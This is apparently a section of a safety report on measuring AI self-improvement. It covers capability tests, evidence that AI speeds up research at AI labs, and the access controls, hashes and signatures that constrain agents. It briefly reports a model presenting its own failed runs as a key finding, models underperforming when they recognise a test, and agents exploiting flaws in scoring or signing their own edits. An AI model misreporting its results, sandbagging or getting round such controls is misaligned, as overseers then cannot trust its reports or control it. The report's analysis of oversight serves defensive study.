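METR's November update also includes tasks that a program can't easily score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

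Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found similar weaknesses when it tested models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over only if a model met all of them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An automated researcher that made this mistake while developing its successor could spend weeks of computing time on a false lead.

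In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that, again, none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in three weeks without any model passing a task.

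The number of tasks a model fully completes can stay near zero through most of its improvement and then rise quickly. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently. At 65% per requirement, it meets all 20 about 0.02% of the time. At 82% it does so about 2% of the time, and at 95% about 36%. Real requirements are not independent, and some are much harder than others, but the same pattern can occur. An inspector who sees zero passes should ask for the partial scores.

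The choice of tasks also affects the count. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Replacing solved tasks keeps a test informative, but it leaves the tasks that models fail. If the best models then pass none of the tasks, that is partly because the testers removed the ones they could pass.

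Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude in which the researcher had chosen a next step that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude model, which knew how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, chosen because the researcher's next step had been good, models won only about 20%, so the result depends greatly on which moments the testers pick. The judge may also have favored proposals from models like itself, since Hong found that models tend to prefer their own output to better human work.

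Chen and colleagues divide the setting of research directions into two problems, checking whether an idea worked and choosing which ideas deserve testing. Better automatic tests make only the first easier. The task of designing evaluations for METR comes closest to the second, and models failed it. This is evidence that current models can't run a whole research program alone, but it is much weaker evidence about a company where people supply the judgment and models do the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns such a company, and estimates that progress there may already be about twice as fast.

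### When test tasks differ from real work

Unlike most real jobs, METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do.

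How a model copes with unclear requests and half-documented systems may be a good guide to its performance in ordinary office work, but a self-improvement loop can be designed to avoid those difficulties. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both worked on well-specified problems with automatic scores because their designers set the problems up that way. A benchmark with the same features may better predict what a model can do in such a loop. An inspector who argued that a model can't improve itself because its time horizons are shorter on messier work would be relying on obstacles that an engineer could remove.

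Tests can also include too few tasks of the right kind. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* examined why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on METR's tasks of two to four hours. There were only six such tasks, most from cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because it could be misused. If so, the zero reflected a training decision rather than a general inability to do tasks of that length.

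*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, one of which is recursive self-improvement. If the tasks are spread evenly, that field has about 19, which is enough to rank models but not to establish that one of them is incapable of self-improvement.

### What zero successes can establish

Suppose testers give an agent 300 chances to produce a better successor and it fails every time. If the trials are independent and its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1%, but they can't say that it is zero. When every trial fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

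An agent with a 1% success rate will probably succeed if an operator lets it try often enough. In 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is ten, and the probability of no success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The table shows how many trials must fail before 1,000 attempts look safe.

| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
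|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.995% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

To keep the chance of any success below 5%, the testers need to run about 58 trials for every attempt the operator will make. Anthropic's safety-research agents cost about $22 an hour. At that price, 300 eight-hour trials would cost about $53,000, and 58,400 would cost about $10 million. A leading AI company could afford $10 million for one task, but not for every skill and every new model.

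The table assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. METR's GPT-5 agent either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks in one range. If 300 trials consist of six runs on each of 50 tasks, they may provide little more information than 50 independent trials, and the upper limit on the success rate is then closer to 6% than to 1%.

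Testers can estimate low success rates with fewer trials by dividing a task into steps. An agent that completes each of five independent steps 40% of the time will complete all five about 1% of the time, and testers can measure the 40% rate with a few dozen trials. But this method assumes that the agent must follow the steps the testers chose. When Højmark and colleagues checked the method in 2024, it tended to underestimate how often agents solved the tasks. An argument from inability that relies on such estimates could therefore wrongly conclude that an agent lacks a capability.

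Repeated attempts help only if something can recognize the successful one. A test suite can find the one good scaffold among 1,000, but no existing program can do the same for research directions, so a person would have to read all 1,000 proposals or pay for the experiments. The calculation is therefore most worrying for work that can be checked automatically, which is where models already do best.

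### The elicitation gap

All these figures describe a model with a particular scaffold, set of tools and budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got from a model and the most anyone could get from it. METR tries to reduce this gap by choosing and adjusting a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before running the real test. But the whole evaluation usually takes a week or two, while someone who wants the model to improve itself can work on the scaffold for months.

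Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated the size of the gap in 2023, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They collected published results on better prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). For each technique, they estimated how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most of the techniques gave the same gain as using more than five times the training computing, and some the same as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning generally cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

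In the example from Anthropic's policy, a normal year of progress increases effective compute 9-fold. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about nine months of progress (log 5 / log 9 of a year), and a 20-fold gain equals about 16 months. A tester who used the plain model would have tested a system that far behind the one a skilled engineer could assemble. The estimates come from 2023 models and from techniques that often suited one benchmark, so they don't carry over exactly to models that developers now train to use tools. The gains from several techniques also don't necessarily multiply when the techniques are combined.

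Later measurements have varied widely. In 2024, METR found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised an agent's success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own changes to prompts and tools added only eight points, which could have been chance. An outside tester who can't train the model may therefore miss most of what its developer could achieve. But the scaffold that Zhang and colleagues evolved roughly tripled a newer model's score without any training, so a small gain from a tester's first few scaffolds doesn't show that the model is close to its best performance.

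Safeguards can also hide ability, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, presumably so that refusals wouldn't lower the score. A model may also underperform when it recognizes a test, and a low score alone doesn't reveal this.

An inspector can allow for better tools by testing a stronger model. If better tools could improve a model as much as 20 times the training compute would, the inspector can test a similar model trained with 20 times as much. If that model fails even with good tools, the weaker one would probably fail with the best tools anyone is likely to build. This method works for small and old models but not for the most capable model in existence, because it requires a stronger model to test.

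### Which systems the argument still covers

At the end of 2026, the argument from inability is sound for systems that can't write code or instructions, such as a speech recognizer, because they can't edit their scaffolds, make tools or run experiments. Such a system can still contribute to a successor if someone trains the next version on its transcripts, so either the claim that it can't improve itself has to exclude that use or the operator has to prevent it.

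For small language models, the argument can work if the testers try hard enough. They would have to give the model a scoring program and thousands of attempts, because keeping the best versions can turn an occasional lucky edit into progress. When He's small model rewrote its own instructions, a few versions scored higher than the original, though the average was much worse. An inspector who looked only at the average would have missed any real gain that an operator could find by keeping the best version and retesting it.

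The argument fails for the leading models on four of the five routes. Agents built on models no stronger than today's have already improved their scaffolds, built tools that raised their scores, written useful training data and trained small models to higher scores. If a leading model failed to do these things in a test, the cause would more likely be a fault in the test than a limit of the model.

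The argument still has some force for research on successors, if that means a model developing a better frontier model without human help. Epoch's and METR's judgment tasks support it, as does the difference between tuning a training script and deciding what to train. Even then, it applies only to systems that work alone, and only for a short time. Suppose that developing a successor requires projects that would take a person 160 hours, and the best model's horizon is 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 160 hours in 7.2 months. If the human times were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, so that the true horizon was 92 hours, it reaches 160 in less than three months. The 160 hours is only an assumption, and a model with a long enough horizon might still lack judgment. But if a developer relied on this margin and repeated its tests twice a year, its model could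 pass the limit between tests.

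## Measurements inside AI companies

Capability tests measure what a model can do alone. At an AI company, researchers supply the judgment that models lack, and together they may improve the next model much faster than either could separately. To find out whether they do, an inspector has to treat the whole company, including its staff, models and computers, as the system. The inspector then checks whether AI speeds up the company's development of AI by more than a stated amount.

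The ideal test would compare an AI company with an identical one whose staff never used AI. No such company exists, so researchers either compare a company's present pace with its past pace, or measure how much AI helps with particular tasks and estimate the total gain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the most detailed comparison of this kind, an assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also says that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The data included scores for internal models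 and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

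The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models take all of them, so a simple average of scores would be misleading. The index instead assigns each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. A computer chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, using this formula:

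score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. The formula predicts that a model with an ability of 130 will score 27% and one with an ability of 150 will score 73%. Two models that took different tests can still get comparable ability ratings if other models took both tests.

METR then compared how fast ability rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for noise in the data, but not for disagreement about how to analyze it. When METR analyzed the data in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

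One of these choices is whose models to count. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case a shared index would understate how good Anthropic's models are.

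The estimate also depends on whether it includes unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. An outside inspector who saw only released products might therefore miss an acceleration visible inside the company.

Even with more data, if the index starts rising twice as fast, that means progress has doubled its pace only if ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. The formula relies on this assumption, which nobody can check directly. The results also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, where models have improved more than on work that needs judgment.

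Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would not necessarily be conclusive even if published.

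The chair of the British Parliament's business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's agreement is some evidence for the conclusions, since a company has reasons to dispute a finding that will bring it closer to regulation. But Anthropic could also benefit if investors believe its research is accelerating, so its agreement can't replace the missing evidence.

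### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the technology site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

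Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term loosely, for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI could be contributing a great deal in this sense while progress stays on its old trend, because the help may only be offsetting the growing difficulty of making discoveries. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer information than the October report, but his remark gives no rate, so an inspector can't use it to revise the earlier finding.

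Progress on public measures of AI capability sped up well before either company's report. Epoch AI examined four measures, including its own index and METR's time horizon, and found a clear acceleration in several around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

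People developed this technique when AI did far less of the research, so a sharp acceleration alone is not evidence of self-improvement. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024 and includes the arrival of reasoning models, so the pace that doubled at Anthropic was already fast.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than additional training computing to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of that number had typically been too high.

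This makes it harder for outsiders to estimate AI's contribution by subtraction. An analyst might take a model's total improvement, remove the part that extra training computing could explain, and credit the rest to better research. If the analyst thinks a model used 10²⁷ operations when it used 10²⁶, they will subtract the effect of a tenfold increase in computing that never happened. Even a correct calculation would not show whether people or AI found the better algorithms, since people found such algorithms for decades before AI could help.

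### How bottlenecks limit a speed-up

Measurements of particular tasks often give much larger numbers than two. One reason is that the tasks AI doesn't speed up limit the gain for the whole project. Suppose a project took 100 hours before AI. If 80 of those hours of work now go ten times faster, they take eight hours, while the other 20 take as long as before. The total falls to 28 hours, so the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster.

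If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the original time that AI speeds up | That part goes 10 times faster | That part goes 100 times faster | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50.3× | 100× |

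When AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, making that work ten times faster again raises the overall speed only from 3.6 to 4.8 times the original. Extending the first tenfold speed-up to another 15% of the work would instead raise it to 6.9 times. An inspector who wants early warning should therefore watch the tasks that AI can't yet do, such as choosing experiments, more closely than further gains in coding.

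The shares refer to time spent before the speed-up. Afterward, the 20 hours of work that AI did not speed up make up 71% of the remaining 28. An inspector who asked staff how they now spend their time might conclude that AI had affected less than a third of the work, when it had affected four-fifths.

Google DeepMind's figure of 88% can be misread in a similar way. A person who gives an agent a few instructions has presumably steered the change, and may have spent a minute on something that once took a day. The overall speedup could therefore exceed 1.14 times (1/0.88), which would be the limit if people still had to do all the work on those changes and only the other 12% were automated.

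Research also includes waiting for experiments to run. An AI system that writes a program in a minute doesn't shorten a three-week training run, although it may help researchers choose better runs or run several at once. The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but they tend to change what they do when part of the work takes less time.

### From faster progress back to faster researchers

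If bottlenecks make the overall speed-up smaller than the speed-up on individual tasks, then a doubled rate of progress should mean that researchers have become more than twice as fast at those tasks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster they have become. She had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates algorithms from training computing. In the example from Anthropic's policy, where each normally triples in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold combined growth in a year. If computing still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress. Because AI's share is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times the normal speed.

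The second step separates researchers' labor from the computing they need to test ideas. If the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. Labor then has to become four times as productive to double the speed, and nine times to triple it. Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes even more labor. Cotra settles on a roughly tenfold increase in labor productivity, which she describes as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

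The match between the two numbers is weak evidence for either. Cotra's estimate would change a good deal with slightly different assumptions, and it assumes that the company did not greatly increase its computing power for experiments. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

Tadepalli (2026) disputes that assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute that researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more of this compute, because otherwise they would wait longer for results.

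Tadepalli starts from a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. Suppose software progress has tripled. If computing for experiments stayed on its old trend, labor must have become about 7.4 times as productive (3^(1/0.55)). If computing rose above its trend in proportion to labor, a threefold rise in each would be enough.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. If AI caused exactly 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it contributed 0.72, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, which implies a pace without AI of more than 1.45 times the old one.

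No single figure for the share is correct, because the effects of the two inputs multiply. When each input triples in the example, extra labor alone would have made software progress 1.8 times as fast, and extra computing alone 1.6 times. Together they make it three times as fast, which is more than the two separate gains combined, so someone has to decide how to divide the remaining gain. If the company bought the extra computing only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI also indirectly caused the gain from computing. A regulator may care less about this division than about which input it can restrict, and Tadepalli thinks the result favors limits on research computing.

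### Code counts and staff surveys

Companies more often publish simpler numbers, such as the share of new code written by AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that this share at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the fall of 2025, and later to 75%. The share doesn't measure time saved. If writing code took 30% of an engineer's day, an AI system that wrote all of it instantly could make the engineer at most 1.4 times as fast. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code.

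Google also completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Moving code from one system to another is repetitive work with a clear test of success, so it is close to a best case for AI. Google also had a reason to publicize that project rather than an average one.

At Anthropic, lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity and not quality. AI can write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and code for an idea that fails counts as much as code the company uses for years.

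Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, nevertheless tried to work out from the eightfold figure how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, their output of code would only double, because the other work would then fill the whole day. To produce eight times as much code, they must also do the other work faster or put less of it into each line.

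The first explanation would mean a large gain in research productivity, and the second could mean almost none. One reader of Kwa's post described testing more product ideas in code than before while finding good ones about as often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions. An inspector would need to see what the extra code was for to choose between the two explanations.

Companies can survey staff about their productivity, but the questions are often vague. Anthropic's staff reported that its model Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. An employee could mean that a normal day's work now takes two hours, or that agents now do three extra days' worth of small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. Only the first would speed up research fourfold if it applied to all of an employee's work.

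Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to define its productivity measure, for instance as the speed-up in each person's own work, and to publish its leaders' estimate of the figure. It also suggested that an outside group survey the staff. METR (2026) criticized a different Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

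### Trials of how much AI helps

In a 2025 trial, METR tested whether programmers can judge how much AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

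A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would therefore have taken 119 minutes with it, while the programmer would have remembered it taking about 80. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, a reported fourfold speed-up would really be about 2.7-fold, and a reported 12-fold one would be about eightfold. Nobody knows whether the error carries over to people who use much better models every day, but it shows that everyone in a group can sincerely report a gain that didn't exist.

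The trial is old evidence about AI itself, because the programmers used models from early 2025. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

The follow-up probably underestimated the gains, because programmers increasingly disliked working without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. These were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. Recruiting people for a comparison with no AI gets harder as AI improves.

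METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two models. In a pilot, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each participant eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

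Since everyone does the same task, participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI. The comparison also bears directly on recursive self-improvement, because it shows whether a newer model helps with AI research more than an older one. But it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with using no model. The pilot covered only one task, which was scored automatically, and models do best on tasks of that kind. By the bottleneck formula, if such work took up 40% of a research team's time, the newer model would make the whole team only about 1.2 times as fast.

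### A wider set of measurements

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking many indicators at once, because each can mislead. Together they are meant to show how far companies have automated AI research, whether this speeds up progress, and whether people still understand and control the process. The "oversight gap" is the paper's term for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets.

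Chan and colleagues think some of the measurements are easy to start with, while others, such as randomized trials, take much more work. The table lists six of the easier ones and one way each could mislead an inspector.

| Measurement | What a change could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Steady progress with fewer people suggests that AI is doing more of the work | The company may have moved work to contractors |
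| Distribution of computing | A larger share for AI agents that do research suggests more automation | The agents may use computing wastefully |
| Capital share of research spending | A shift from salaries to computing suggests that machines are replacing labor | Chip prices or salaries may have changed |
| Researchers' use of time | More time checking AI's work and less time doing experiments suggests a change in who does the research | Staff may record their time carelessly |
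| AI use in high-stakes decisions | More use suggests that AI is moving from coding to direction | A person may approve every decision without examining it |
| AI permission lists | More actions without approval suggest less human control | Permissions don't show how often AI uses them |

Some combinations of measurements are more informative than any single measurement. For example, Chan and colleagues would worry if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research. They would also measure progress in safety research separately from progress in capabilities, because AI could speed up one more than the other.

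Other measurements take more work, such as counting the incidents in which AI systems subverted the research process and studying in retrospect how well people oversaw that process. A retrospective study could sample serious errors and count how many of them were missed by human reviewers. A company that found very few errors might have good AI systems or bad reviewers, so a low number of errors would not be reassuring by itself.

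Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. They also propose that outside groups estimate what they can from public sources, starting with headcount and the distribution of computing. An industry total would keep each company's figures private, but it could also hide the fact that one company had automated most of its research. A regulator checking a claim about a particular company would need that company's own figures.

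### When the trend misleads

AI could be contributing to a company's research even if the trend is flat, like Google DeepMind's. Suppose a company with 100 researchers makes steady progress. A year later, it has moved 50 of them to product work, and the other 50 keep up the same pace with AI. AI has doubled the output of each remaining researcher, and progress could speed up at once if the company moved everyone back. The trend can also stay flat because discoveries become harder about as fast as AI becomes more helpful, in which case progress would have slowed without AI.

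Measurement error can hide an acceleration too. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, with an interval that runs from about 21% below that figure to about 47% above it. If Google DeepMind's index were equally noisy, a measured ratio of 1 would be compatible with a true ratio between about 0.79 and 1.47. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. An index that noisy could easily miss a speedup of that size.

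Public data can be even less precise. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. GPT-4's uncertainty range is 120.8 to 130.1, so the true gain over those 15 months could have been about nine points or nothing. Any estimate of acceleration that uses this period as its baseline is subject to the same uncertainty.

Because results lag behind research, a company could also truthfully report a flat trend for months after its agents began designing better training methods.

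A rising trend can have causes other than AI's own work. A company may hire more researchers, buy more computing power, find a new technique or train its models more closely on the kinds of tasks in the index. Overall growth can also accelerate when none of the parts is accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, came to make up a larger share of the total.

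Research progress could follow the same pattern. If an old training method improves slowly and a new one quickly, both at constant rates, overall progress accelerates as the new method comes to account for more of a model's ability. This could happen even if AI's contribution to the research stayed the same.

A company could separate AI's effect from these other causes by giving each new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, a month before the rest. Hiring, computing and new techniques would affect both halves alike, so a difference in their progress would be due to the model. As in METR's pilot, the experiment would measure the new model's advantage over the previous model, not over having no AI. The measured advantage would be too low if the second group used tools or discoveries from the first. A month may also be too short for better research ideas to show results.

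## Access controls and records of change

A developer that can't show its system lacks the ability to improve itself can instead remove the access the system would need to do so. The resulting claim depends on whether the restrictions hold and cover every route to self-improvement, not on elicitation or forecasts of better tools.

An agent acts through a computer account, as an employee does. When it tries to change a file or start a program, the operating system checks whether the account has permission. To use other machines, the agent also needs credentials, such as a password or a digital key. The developer can give the account only the permissions the agent's job requires and log every request. An inspector needs the log as well as the list of permissions, because someone could change the list and later change it back.

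| Route | Permission it needs | Control that removes it | Record that shows the control held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold edits | Write access to the agent's code and instructions | Read-only files, and a rule that only signed versions run | The scaffold's hash at every start, matched to a signed version |
| Tools and memory | Storage that later tasks can read | A full reset after each task, or human review of each saved item | The hash of the starting files for each task, or the log of reviews |
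| Training data | A path from the agent's outputs into a training set | A rule that training sets accept only data of known origin and exclude the agent's outputs | A signed record of where each item came from |
| Weight changes | Write access to the weights, or the ability to start training | Read-only weights, and separate credentials for training systems | The hash of the weights behind each response, and the log of training jobs |
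| Research on successors | Access to training code, and computing for experiments | No credentials for training systems, a computing limit, and human approval of changes | Job logs for each account, and signed approvals |

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that, for every route, the parts of a system that a control restricts must not be able to override that control. For example, a coding agent might be able to propose new skills but not change the security tests or expand its own permissions.

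### Checking that the weights have not changed

Anyone with both weight files can compare them directly, but developers rarely want to hand their weights to an inspector. A cryptographic hash function lets the inspector compare the files without receiving them. It turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 version. The hash is always the same for the same file, but changes completely if a single weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, and finding one by guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) attempts.

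The developer can therefore give the inspector the hash on the first day and compute it again on the last. If the two match, the files are identical. The check is also quick. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills 140 gigabytes, which a processor that hashes two gigabytes a second can check in 70 seconds.

A model usually consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for listing every file with its hash and putting one digital signature on the whole list. The list can include configuration files and datasets as well as weights. The developer signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Replacing or removing even one file invalidates the signature.

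The list has to cover everything the server loads. Developers often train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original file alone. Scrivens's language-model experiment worked this way, so an inspector who hashed only the original file would have found no change.

Checks on the first and last day also miss any change that someone reverses in between. Weights can change unintentionally too. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) reports that during an experiment, an automatic migration of model files replaced the weights behind two of the groups under comparison, without any action by an operator. The paper recommends recording which weights produced each response and excluding any run in which that record changes or is missing.

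*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends checking the hash of a running model periodically, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. Without such a channel, whoever controls the server could make it report the old hash while it runs different weights.

Hashes are much less useful during training, because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a snapshot at each step, but warn that storage would become a bottleneck. For the 140-gigabyte model, 100,000 steps would produce 14 million gigabytes of weights alone. They also suggest making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun it to check the result, but this needs more research. For now, a hash can help show that a finished model has not changed, but not that a model in training learned only from what its developer intended.

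### Signed scaffolds and reviewed memory

The same signatures work for a scaffold. A developer can keep every version in a version-control system, which records who changed what and when, and set the server to run only versions that a person has signed. The signing key must be on a machine the agent can't use, or the agent could sign its own edits.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procedure for agents that write reusable skills. The agent tests each new skill in an isolated environment with no access to outside services or production data. If the skill passes, it goes into a staging library, and a human reviewer decides whether to move it into the library that the working agent uses. Because the library is under version control, the developer can restore any earlier state. The guide treats changes to the weights as out of scope for current production systems.

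*The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes storing the agent's rules in the same log as its actions. An inspector could then replay a task as it ran before a particular self-modification, see where the agent's behavior began to differ, and use this to measure what the modification achieved. The paper doesn't test the idea on a self-improving agent.

A system can be allowed to edit most of its scaffold while other parts stay protected. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that improves itself under such limits. Each proposed version runs in a fresh, isolated environment with the network off by default, and the agent never has access to the scoring programs or the credentials. If an edit changes a protected file by even one byte, the system rejects it before scoring. The system also holds any unusually large gain for review, since the agent may have found a flaw in the scoring.

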